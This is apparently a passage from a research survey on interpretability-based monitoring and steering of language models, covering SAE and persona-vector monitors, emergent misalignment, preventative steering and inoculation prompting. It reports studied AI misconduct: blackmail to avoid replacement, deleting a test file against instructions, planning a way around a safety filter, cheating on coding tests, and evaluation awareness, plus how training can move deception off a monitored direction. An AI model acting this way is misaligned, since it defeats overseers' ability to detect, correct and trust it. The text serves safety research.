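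These results suggest that recognizing tests made the model look somewhat better in audits, but not that this recognition hid severe misbehavior. Misuse may have increased for another reason. Prompts about tests and monitoring may also make a model more suspicious, so subtracting these directions could make it trust malicious users more, whether or not it represents the conversation as a test. Using a sentence about a train as a control doesn't rule this out.

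Anthropic also used suppression in a 24-hour safety check before it let employees use the model as an agent. The check found no sign of coherent misaligned goals, but it missed the most worrying behaviors, which appeared only in later internal use. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that two later models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5, had significant rates of evaluation awareness and did not always put it into words.

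### How monitors fail

The best-measured failures come from changes in the data, which affected SAE probes more than ordinary ones. A monitor can also fail because the SAE has no feature for the concept. In one training episode, Mythos Preview deleted a test file despite instructions not to modify any. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a grader on about 10% of the tokens, but Anthropic found no corresponding SAE feature and suspects its SAE was too small to learn one.

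Monitoring can also fail when a conversation contains a trait that the model isn't acting on. Anthropic cautions that its emotion vectors respond to the emotions of any character in the text, including the user. Persona vectors may have the same problem, because researchers usually build them by contrasting answers that show the trait with answers that don't, without including answers that merely discuss it, such as a summary of a novel about a murderer. Researchers can add such cases to a probe's training data, and Smith and colleagues' probe distinguished harmful requests from harmless requests about harmful text.

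A feature's label can overstate what the feature tracks, even when the feature responds to the model's own actions. In one coding session, a safety filter blocked a dangerous setting, and Mythos Preview planned a way around the block. Features labelled for evasion and policy violations were active, but the verbalizer described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a judgment that doing so was wrong.

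Training can also move a concept off the monitored direction. Suppose a monitor reads the direction (1, 0), while a later layer produces deceptive text in proportion to the projection on (0.8, 0.6). For an activation of (2, 0), the monitor reads 2 and the later layer reads 1.6. Training that penalizes high monitor readings could stop the deception, or it could change the activation to (0, 2.67). With that change, the monitor reads 0, but the later layer still reads 1.6 and the deception continues.

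Anthropic never used feature activations as a direct training signal for Mythos Preview, which avoids the strongest form of this pressure. But it sometimes corrected training problems that the features had revealed. Over many rounds, such corrections could still select for problems that the features don't detect.

Directions can also change without pressure from a monitor. Anthropic found that the effects of individual features on behavior often changed during post-training, and the persona vectors in OLMo-3-7B shifted considerably during pre-training. Developers therefore need to retest a monitor on each new version of a model, using examples of the behavior from that version.

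## Detecting and limiting character changes caused by training

Further training can change how a model behaves in every later conversation, sometimes in ways that have little to do with the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. The resulting model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

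Nadaf notes that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance, so rates from different studies aren't directly comparable. The misalignment largely disappeared when the user in the training data requested the flawed code for a security course. The model therefore seems to learn something about the kind of character who would give such answers, as well as how to write flawed code.

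### OpenAI's persona features

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) showed that training data other than insecure code can also cause broad misalignment. The OpenAI team had GPT-4o write thousands of questions in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on the wrong answers in any one field made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. After training on bad car advice, for instance, it suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

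The team then used an SAE to find out what had changed inside the model:

1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer, using pre-training text.
2. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.
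4. They examined the texts that activated these ten features most strongly.

The most powerful of the ten features was feature 10, named "toxic persona". It responded to quotes from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that tell a chatbot to play a role. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine features represented sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

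Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters in pre-training, some of them malicious. When a malicious character is more active, the wrong answers in the fine-tuning data become more likely, so training strengthens that character and the model also shows its other habits. The team found similar results with reinforcement learning. When they rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, it became misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned personas such as "AntiGPT".

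The rise in the toxic persona feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had ranked the features using nine of the same misaligned models. Their experiments mixing good and bad training answers are better evidence. The feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the answers were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad answers for health advice and 75% for code.

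The researchers already knew what kind of misbehavior to look for, which made the search easier. They also tried ranking features by their activation on the training data alone, without the 44 prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100, but someone would have had to recognize them as a warning.

### The same search in open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good answers from the same field, to cancel out changes due to the subject matter. In the misaligned models, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play were more active, and features for refusal and the assistant's identity were less active.

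The researchers steered with 126 features whose labels looked relevant, and 25 caused misalignment. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. The strongest feature in Qwen 2.5 7B reached only 16%, less than fine-tuning did. In the three smaller models, the researchers also steered with random features from the same lists of the most changed ones. These almost never caused coherent misalignment, so the labels helped identify the important features. The size of a feature's change had no correlation with the effect of steering.

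*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning, besides strengthening a malicious character, damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct. To separate the two effects, the paper suggests fine-tuning a model on harmful data while training it to give its original questionnaire answers when playing each character. If the assistant still became malicious, that damage would not be necessary for misalignment.

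### Recovery that depends on the prompt

Emergent misalignment appeared easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on the same number of correct health answers reduced the score to 0.5%.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that models fine-tuned on harmful data and then on good data can still misbehave when a prompt resembles the harmful data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good chat answers. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but the rate rose about tenfold, to 0.41%, when the system prompt asked for answers formatted as Python strings.

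That is still a low rate, but mixing the good and bad data in one training set had a much larger effect. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under standard conditions and 22.3% of the time with the Python prompt. Even 5% insecure code caused some misalignment with this prompt. The toxic persona feature may therefore have been detecting a real problem at 5% bad data that the 44 test prompts missed. Neither study measured both the feature and this hidden misalignment in the same model.

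### Measuring a shift along a persona vector

A persona vector offers a simpler check for a trait that researchers can name in advance. They run the model on the same prompts before and after fine-tuning, average its activations each time, and project the difference onto the trait's unit vector v:

shift = (ā_after − ā_before) · v

In the earlier three-number example, v was (0.95, 0, −0.32), and the projections of the trait and non-trait averages were 1.58 apart. If fine-tuning on bad answers moves the average activation from (0.6, 1, 0.5) to (1.6, 1, 0.5), the shift along v is 0.95, or 60% of that distance. If fine-tuning on good answers from the same field causes a shift of 0.6, only the remaining 0.35 is due to the answers being bad.

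The Decoder reports that Anthropic suggests tracking character changes throughout training, for example while a model learns from human feedback. A single direction may capture the effects of several kinds of harmful data. Nadaf compared three versions of a Qwen model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. Their activations had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes to the weights.

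A large shift along a direction is a reason to test the model's behavior, but it doesn't show that the direction caused a change in behavior. Vetter and colleagues found no link between how far an SAE feature shifted and whether it caused a behavior change, and *Social Priors* found that capping the shift along the Assistant Axis left the model's new attitudes intact. A small shift is reassuring only about the chosen trait. Some models also refuse to produce the answers needed to compute a vector, as gpt-oss-20b did for evil.

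### Scoring data before training

Developers can also use a persona vector to look for harmful examples before training on them. They run the model on each example and project its average activation over the answer onto the vector. Because activations depend on the preceding text, the same insecure code can have a different projection after an ordinary request than after a request from a security teacher.

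As in monitoring, a raw projection can be high just because the text discusses the trait. A better measure subtracts the projection of the model's own answer to the same question, so that the model's own answers score zero, as they should. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (September 2025), Runjin Chen and Arditi found that fine-tuning a model on its own answers did not make it evil, sycophantic or more prone to hallucination.

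According to The Decoder, Anthropic's method found examples that promote these traits in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Some of these examples did not look harmful to people, and a language model judge failed to flag others. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports higher accuracy from combining persona vectors with estimates of how each example would change the model's weights.

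High scores can also point to data that does little harm. Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated the features that had caused misalignment. The top documents included descriptions of villains, sarcastic opinion pieces and first-person accounts of abuse. They then lightly edited top-ranked documents into answers to questions and fine-tuned models on these answers. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a case where about a third of the answers were incoherent.

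When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new questions and answers based on such documents, the rate in Gemma 3 27B reached 10.4% with few incoherent answers, compared with 4.0% when the same procedure used random documents. Both the subject and the form of the data therefore matter, and a filter based only on feature activations could remove many harmless texts. These experiments concern fine-tuning, so removing the same documents from pre-training might have a different effect.

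### Preventative steering

Preventative steering lets developers train on data that would otherwise teach the model an unwanted trait. It has three steps:

1. Compute a persona vector for the trait, such as hallucination.
2. Add a multiple of the vector to the activations during fine-tuning. The steered model already shows the trait, so the weights have less reason to change in order to produce it.
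3. Remove the vector when training ends.

The Decoder quotes Anthropic's comparison with a vaccine. The arithmetic is closer to a temporary support that carries part of a load. Suppose the data fit best when an activation's projection on the trait vector is 3. The weights supply a projection *w*, initially 0, and steering supplies *s*. If the loss is (*w* + *s* − 3)², training moves *w* towards 3 − *s*, which is the projection that remains once the steering stops:

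| Change to the projection during training | Projection left afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Add 2 | 1 |
| Add 3 | 0 |
| Add 4 | −1 |
| Subtract 2 | 5 |
| Delete it | 0, because *w* no longer affects the loss |

A real model can fit the data in many other ways, but this simple example helps to explain several of the results below. It also shows how the method differs from steering after training, when the weights have already learned to supply 3 and the developer has to subtract it every time the model runs.

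Runjin Chen and Arditi compared the two methods by teaching Qwen 2.5 7B 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. To the model, an unfamiliar fact resembles an invented one, so learning new facts can also make it more willing to invent things. The researchers chose the steering strength that returned hallucination to its original level:

| Model | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6% |
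| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93% |
| Fine-tuning, then steering after training | 37% |
| Fine-tuning with preventative steering | 79% |

Steering after training also substantially lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while preventative steering preserved them. On medical data that didn't teach the unwanted traits, preventative steering pushed sycophancy and hallucination below their original levels, to nearly zero, which matches the overshoot in the simple model. MMLU scores barely changed, but the test doesn't measure whether the model became too reluctant to agree or to answer.

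### Independent tests

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* tested the method on three models and found that it removed much less of the trait. Fine-tuning on harmful data had raised trait scores from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows what remained at the highest steering strength, and how often attacks from the HarmBench safety test succeeded without and with steering:

| Model | Trait | Trait score with steering | Successful attacks |
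|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% → 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% → 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

The audit may have found a weaker effect because it steered only one layer, whereas Runjin Chen and Arditi steered all layers. The hallucination vector changed refusals far more than hallucination. Much of the change in refusals may be a return to normal, since fine-tuning on the hallucination data had apparently made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

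The safety tests also gave conflicting results. In the larger Qwen model, sycophancy steering left HarmBench results unchanged but raised compliance with unsafe requests on XSTest from 42% to 59%. MMLU scores and coherence stayed almost constant throughout, so they did not reflect these changes. Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences are unreliable, but the falls of 39 to 85 points are probably too large to be due to chance.

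The audit doesn't show which method is better, because it applied steering after training only to the original models, not the fine-tuned ones. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steered a misaligned model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Steering it towards honesty reduced misaligned answers from 40.7% to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another.

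### Deleting or opposing the direction during training

Nadaf tested the last row of the simple model, deleting the projection, by removing a small set of persona directions from the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model throughout fine-tuning. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%. Removing random directions left it at 27.5%. When he removed the persona directions only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by 36%. The directions were evidently important for learning the behavior, but the fine-tuned model could mostly produce it without them.

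The model also failed to learn the narrow task of giving bad advice in one field. Nadaf measured task learning with the same alignment scores, so a model that always gives good advice fails by definition. Still, this method may be unsuitable when the developer wants the model to learn something that depends on the removed directions.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, also deleted a persona direction during training. Misalignment was 2.0%, compared with 5.1% when they deleted a random direction. In another experiment, which Nadaf describes, they subtracted the persona direction during training instead, and misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. The simple model predicts this, because the weights have to compensate for what the steering subtracts. However, the experiment used one 7-billion-parameter model and a single run for each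 condition.

### Inoculation with a prompt

A prompt can serve the same purpose as the added vector. Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples and left it out after training. This substantially reduced emergent misalignment in all three settings they tested. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, point out that this method is easier to use than steering because it only requires changing the prompt.

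But Dubiński and colleagues found that the inoculation prompt can become a trigger for the behavior it suppressed. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "evil" prompt, and the model later became misaligned even when told to be a truth-seeking AI. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. The prompts that most strongly brought back the suppressed behavior produced activations closest to those from the inoculation prompt, and this similarity predicted their effect better than measures based on text alone.

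Preventative steering could have the same weakness. If a user's prompt moves the activations along the trait vector, it partly recreates the training conditions, and the model may show the behavior it learned under them. The audit and the follow-up experiments didn't test for this. A good test would repeat the questions with prompts that resemble the training data and with prompts that raise the projection onto the trait vector.

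### Steering during reinforcement learning

Steering can also help a model learn a behavior it rarely shows. In GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, the model writes several answers to each question, and training favors those that score above the group's average. If none of the answers shows the desired behavior, the model gets no signal to learn it.

*VSPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with vector-steered policy optimization. The method generates each answer in a group with a different amount of steering, such as −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. The reward is the score for correctness plus a multiple of the steering strength. For example, if a correct answer earns 1 point, the multiple is 1, and the first, second and fourth answers are correct, the rewards are 0.70, 0.85, 0, 1.15 and 0.30. Training favors the three correct answers because their rewards are above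 the average of 0.60, and it favors the one with positive steering most. The model is updated without the vector, so it learns to produce such answers without steering.

The main experiments used Qwen3-4B. Zhang and colleagues trained it to explain its answers at an expert level on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU:

| Model | Expertise score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.3 | 44.0% |
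| GRPO with a reward for expertise | 30.6 | 63.5% |
| VSPO | 64.3 | 75.4% |

In a test where the user insisted on a wrong answer, VSPO raised accuracy from 23.6% to 64.2%. However, during training the method rewards the steering strength itself, without checking whether a steered answer shows the behavior. If an expertise vector also contains formality, the model earns the same reward for becoming more formal. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of the vector.

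### Using one direction for both training and monitoring

If a developer uses a persona vector in training, the same vector becomes a weaker check on the result, because training has directly changed what it measures. Training against a monitor can move a trait off the monitored direction. Deleting the direction during training can do the same, because the data still reward the trait.

The risk is realistic, since Moskvoretskii and colleagues' three vectors for evil all worked despite their different directions. Preventative steering should create less pressure to use a second direction than deletion does, because the added vector supplies some, but perhaps not all, of the shift that the data would otherwise train into the model. In the audit, at least 70% of the hallucination score remained in every model. The researchers measured that score with a judge rather than with projections, so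 we don't know whether the hallucination vector would have detected the remaining problem.

Some directions survive changes to a model. Nadaf edited a model's weights to remove the persona directions, but adding the directions to the activations brought the behavior back as easily as before. When he recomputed the directions, about 97% of their content lay in the space he had tried to clear, so a monitor could still have found them. Zhang and colleagues' expertise vector also still steered the model throughout VSPO training. However, they did not test the vector as a monitor, and a direction that still steers may need a new alarm threshold.

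Developers can reduce the risk by keeping one detector out of training, such as an SAE feature or a vector computed from a different kind of text. That detector may still overlap with the direction used in training, so they also need to test the model's behavior, including with prompts that resemble the harmful data.

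## Steering behaviour by changing activations

Steering a model after training changes its activations while it runs but not its weights, so the original behavior returns when the steering stops. Researchers use steering to control models and to test whether a direction affects behavior.

### Three operations

Let h be an activation and v a vector of length 1. The simplest operation adds a fixed amount of the vector:

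h ← h + αv

The number α is the steering strength, and a negative value pushes the activation the other way. The second operation removes the component along v by subtracting the projection:

h ← h − (h·v)v

The activation (2, 1) has a projection of 2 on the direction (0.6, 0.8), so removal subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the direction. Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, whereas removal gives them all a projection of zero. Zero isn't always the normal value, so removal can also change activations on ordinary text. If their average projection is 5, removal shifts them by about 5 units. Activation capping, used with the Assistant Axis, is a gentler method that changes an activation only when its projection passes a limit.

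The third operation clamps an SAE feature, which means holding its strength at a chosen value. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write out the procedure that Templeton and colleagues used. It encodes the activation, saves the reconstruction error, replaces the feature's strength f with α, decodes the new code and adds the error back. Everything except the chosen feature cancels, which leaves

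h ← h + (α − f)d

where d is the feature's direction. Clamping is therefore addition with an amount that depends on how active the feature already is.

The four-direction SAE from earlier encoded the activation (3, 0.5) as (3, 0, 0, 0). Clamping the first feature at 10 changes the activation to (10, 0.5). Clamping the second feature at 0 changes nothing, because the encoder had already set it to 0. Removing the direction (0, 1) from the activation would also delete the 0.5 that is missing from the code, so switching a feature off can leave some of the concept in the activation.

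### Layer, tokens and strength

A change at an early layer passes through more of the model's computation, but an abstract concept may not have formed there yet. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares steering with prompting and fine-tuning, tested two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. Difference-of-means vectors worked better at the earlier layer in both, scoring 0.30 against 0.18 in the smaller model and 0.32 against 0.16 in the larger one, on a scale from 0 to 2.

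Researchers must also choose which tokens to steer. Jørgensen and Hansen steered every token, including the special start-of-text token. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) instead trains vectors for use on the prompt alone, so steering affects the answer's tokens only through their attention to the prompt. Steering the answer as well can compound the effect, because each new token then depends on earlier ones that were also generated under steering.

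Steering strength has no standard unit, and a strength of 50 means little without the length of the activation it changes. Sun and Zhang multiplied their persona vector by up to 5 without first scaling it to length 1. Wu and colleagues multiplied a steering factor by the strongest activation they had seen for the concept. They tried 14 factors per concept, chose the one that worked best on five instructions and tested it on five others.

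### Why strong steering breaks fluency

Suppose an activation has length 100 and is perpendicular to v. Adding 50 units along v increases its length to √(100² + 50²), or about 112, and turns it by 27 degrees. Most transformers rescale an activation to a standard length before each layer processes it. After rescaling, the original activation's contribution is 100/112, or 89%, of what it would have been without the addition.

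| Units added | New length | Turn | Original content after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 103 | 14° | 97% |
| 50 | 112 | 27° | 89% |
| 100 | 141 | 45° | 71% |
| 200 | 224 | 63° | 45% |
| 400 | 412 | 76° | 24% |

The original activation contains the grammar of the sentence, the user's question and the facts needed to answer it. Adding a little of the steering vector v barely weakens this information, but when 400 units are added, the next layer receives mostly v. Strong steering also disturbs other concepts. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to v gains 5 units when 50 are added and 40 when 400 are added. A gain of 40 may exceed the direction's highest value in ordinary text.

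Experiments have found that steering has side effects. In the *AxBench* experiments, instruction-following scores fell steadily as steering strength increased, with every steering method Wu and colleagues used. When Sun and Zhang applied their altruism vector at extreme strengths, Qwen gave less varied answers, used grandiose language, made choices that contradicted its stated reasoning and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Steering can also weaken a model's safeguards.

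### Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration of steering by clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. Lee (2024) reported in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* that Anthropic let the public talk to the modified model for 24 hours. The model brought up the bridge whatever the user asked.

Lee describes the change as adding the feature's vector at every word, while the researchers describe clamping the feature. The two are nearly equivalent because the feature is zero on most text, where clamping adds the same amount each time.

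The demonstration showed that one SAE feature could redirect a commercial model. But the feature was a vivid example from a dictionary of millions, and a chatbot that keeps returning to one subject isn't under useful control. Later studies have had to show that steering can change a behavior without taking over the whole answer.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Anthropic, April 2026) studies a much newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "afraid" and "brooding", and had the model write short stories about characters who feel each one. They then ran the stories back through the model, recorded its activations and computed a vector for each emotion.

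To check that the vectors respond to more than emotional words, researchers gave the model messages that differed only in the dose of Tylenol a user reported taking before asking for advice. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model answered, and the "calm" vector became less active.

The vectors also predicted the model's preferences. The researchers offered the model pairs of activities from a list of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people. It tended to choose the activity that more strongly activated the vectors for pleasant emotions. Steering with one of these vectors while the model read an option made it more likely to choose that option.

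In the most serious test, a fictional scenario, the model works as a company's email assistant. It learns that another system will replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. Anthropic says the released model rarely behaves this way.

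Other emotions had less predictable effects. Moderate anger increased blackmail, but strong anger led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Reducing nervousness also increased blackmail.

The second test used programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly. In one, it had to sum a list of numbers within an impossible time limit, and it found a shortcut that worked only on the test data. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failed attempt, peaked as the model considered cheating, and subsided once the tests passed. Steering with the "desperate" vector increased cheating, which confirmed that the vector influenced the outcome, and steering with the "calm" vector reduced it.

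Damage to the model's fluency can't easily explain these results, because adding the desperation vector increased the bad behavior and adding the calm vector reduced it. But desperation and calm are near-opposites, so both experiments could depend on a single direction for agitation rather than two separate causes.

The text contained different clues depending on which vector the researchers changed. When they reduced calm, the model wrote outbursts in capital letters as it cheated. When they increased desperation, cheating rose by just as much, but in some cases the model's reasoning looked composed and methodical. A monitor that reads only the text could miss such a case. Because the researchers induced the desperation artificially, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens without steering.

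*Gemotions*, an unreviewed replication on the open model Gemma 4 31B, found effects in the same directions but much smaller:

| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Calm subtracted | 91% |
| Desperation added | 89% |
| None | 86% |
| Calm added | 82% |

The starting rate of 86% left little room for an increase. Reliably distinguishing 89% from 86% would take about 1,900 runs per condition, so the desperation result is weak unless the sample was very large. The replication also used stories written by a Gemini model, whereas Claude wrote its own.

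Anthropic calls these patterns "functional emotions" and says they don't show that the model feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) finds only partial support even for the functional claim. The vectors change what the model writes, but emotions in animals also reorganize attention, motivation and the speed of decisions. The steering results don't depend on which description is right.

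### Ratings, projections and choices

The blackmail experiment measured an action, but many steering studies measure only a judge model's rating of the answer. Sun and Zhang compared three measures of altruism in six economic games: a judge's rating, the projection onto the altruism vector, and the choice itself, such as the number of dollars given away.

They first changed only the prompt. Answers given under instructions that encouraged altruism had higher ratings and higher projections. Projections were also higher in games where those instructions raised the ratings more.

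Adding a vector automatically raises the projection onto it, so the projection is not an independent check under steering. The important comparison is therefore between the rating and the model's choice. In one game, the model has caused another player to lose $100 and decides how much to pay in compensation. At the highest steering strength, the altruism rating tripled but the payment rose by only 50%. The mismatch was larger for the forgiveness vector.

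Steering also changed the reasons the model gave. In the game where it divides $100 with a passive partner, the word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per answer under strong negative steering, 0.2 times without steering and 0.02 times under strong positive steering. Such changes could easily bias a judge's ratings of the model's conduct.

Sun and Zhang also computed a vector for expecting altruism from others. They reversed the games so that the model had to predict what the other player would give. The expectation vector changed these predictions more than the original altruism vector did, so the model seems to represent its own generosity at least partly separately from the generosity it expects of others. A developer may want a negotiating agent that is generous but doesn't expect generosity in return.

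### Which concepts and traits respond

Results for altruism or desperation may not hold for other traits. A 2026 paper in *Science* used recursive feature machines to find directions for 512 concepts. This method fits a nonlinear predictor to labelled activations, measures the directions in which changing an activation alters the prediction most, and refits the predictor with more weight on those directions.

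The method can find a direction that a difference of means misses. Suppose the first number of an activation is 2 or −2, equally often, when a concept is present, and 0 when it is absent. Both groups average 0, so the difference of means is zero. A predictor that learns the square of the first number is sensitive to that axis, but this doesn't determine which way to steer along it. The directions in the *Science* paper transferred across languages, much as the English Assistant Axis did in Qwen.

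Zeng and colleagues studied which traits resist steering. They called a trait natural if the model already showed it by default, steerable if its score started lower and the steering vector raised it by at least 10 points out of 100, and intractable if the vector had little effect or the method couldn't produce one.

| Group of traits | Number | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
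|---|---|---|---|
| Manner of a therapist | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General style and character | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 5 |
| Manner of a primary school teacher | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Carrying out tasks | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

Steering mostly amplified habits that developers try to train away. In Qwen3-8B, the five traits with the largest gains were exaggeration, impoliteness, rigid adherence to protocol, hallucination and emotional enmeshment with a patient. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged seven of the 17 therapist traits desirable and ten undesirable. The seven desirable traits included all six natural ones. All ten undesirable traits were steerable in Qwen, and at least nine were steerable in gpt-oss-20b.

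The categories are rough. Zeng and colleagues averaged the gain over all the layers they tested, so a trait could count as intractable even if steering worked at one layer. They also didn't compare the vectors with random vectors of the same length, which would have shown how much of each gain was specific to the trait.

They then steered Qwen3-8B with two vectors at once, for all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits. Both traits appeared in 64 pairs, and one dominated in 67. In the other 40, both were clearly weaker than when each was steered alone. The traits in these 40 pairs were all steerable rather than natural.

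Zeng and colleagues conclude that natural traits act as anchors. This result may partly follow from how the comparison was set up, because a natural trait scores at least 70 without its vector. Adding two perpendicular vectors at full strength moves the activation 1.4 times as far as adding one, so some of the 40 failures could come from that larger disturbance rather than from a conflict between the traits.

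### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* was the first large test of whether steering works better than prompting, such as asking a model to be polite. Its 500 concepts came from automatic labels for Gemma Scope features. The models answered ordinary instructions, and a judge gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is 0 if any of them is 0.

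The table also shows how well each method detected concepts in text:

| Method | Steering score (0–2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning with LoReFT | 0.741 | – |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen by detection | 0.157 | 0.917 |
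| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

LoRA trains a small set of extra weights, and LoReFT trains a small edit to the activations. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one direction from examples and optimizes it jointly for detection and steering. For the prompting score, another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept.

A method that detects concepts well may not steer well. The linear probe detected concepts as well as the difference of means but steered less than half as well, perhaps because it relied on activation values that later layers barely use. Choosing SAE features by how well they detect concepts raised their detection AUC from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve their steering.

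Prompting's score rose from about 0.7 in the model with 2 billion parameters to almost 1.1 in the one with 9 billion, while the score for steering with the difference of means hardly changed. If that trend continues, the gap between the two methods will be wider in the much larger models people use now, though two models are weak evidence of a trend.

The test favors prompting in some ways. Chat models learn to follow instructions in post-training, and "include this topic" is an easy instruction. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) objects that concepts taken from SAE features are often too fine-grained. Wu and colleagues themselves partly attribute the SAEs' poor result to shallow labels.

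Jørgensen and Hansen tested that explanation by labelling features in Gemma 2 9B with tags such as "baseball" from posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each feature and tag, they checked whether the feature was active on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag and a small share in others. They kept the best 50 matches and chose the steering strength separately for each. On several forums, the SAE features scored about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, but still lower than prompting.

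This only partly restores the case for SAE steering. The LoRA score comes from the original concepts, while the SAE score comes from common topics with simple names. Prompting also scored higher on these topics, so they were probably easier for every method, and LoRA might have scored higher on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend the method for products. They call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it useful for checking what a feature means.

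Newer methods have narrowed the gap with prompting and outperformed it on some tests. *HyperSteer* (2025) trains a second network to produce steering vectors and came close to prompting on concepts seen in training. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) uses steering designed to imitate the effect of a prompt. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (October 2026) reported a method that beat every other activation method in all 12 combinations of test and model. On the *AxBench* concepts, it scored 0.36 to 0.47 points higher than a difference of means. Prompting was still better on those concepts, but the new method beat it on truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models.

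Which method works better therefore depends on the target. Prompting is hard to beat for putting a topic into an answer, while steering may work better for traits that a model can't easily adopt on request. Telling a model to be truthful, for example, doesn't help when it mistakes a common misconception for a fact. Tuning the new method's settings for each concept added 0.14 to 0.19 points on *AxBench*, which accounts for part of its lead.

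These scores leave out most side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out that *AxBench* checks only for the concept itself, fluency and instruction following. A vector could make a model worse at arithmetic or more likely to invent sources and still score well.

### Different vectors with the same effect

In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that many different vectors have the same effect on behavior, so behavior can't establish that a vector is the model's own representation of a concept. Researchers often treat successful steering as evidence that it is.

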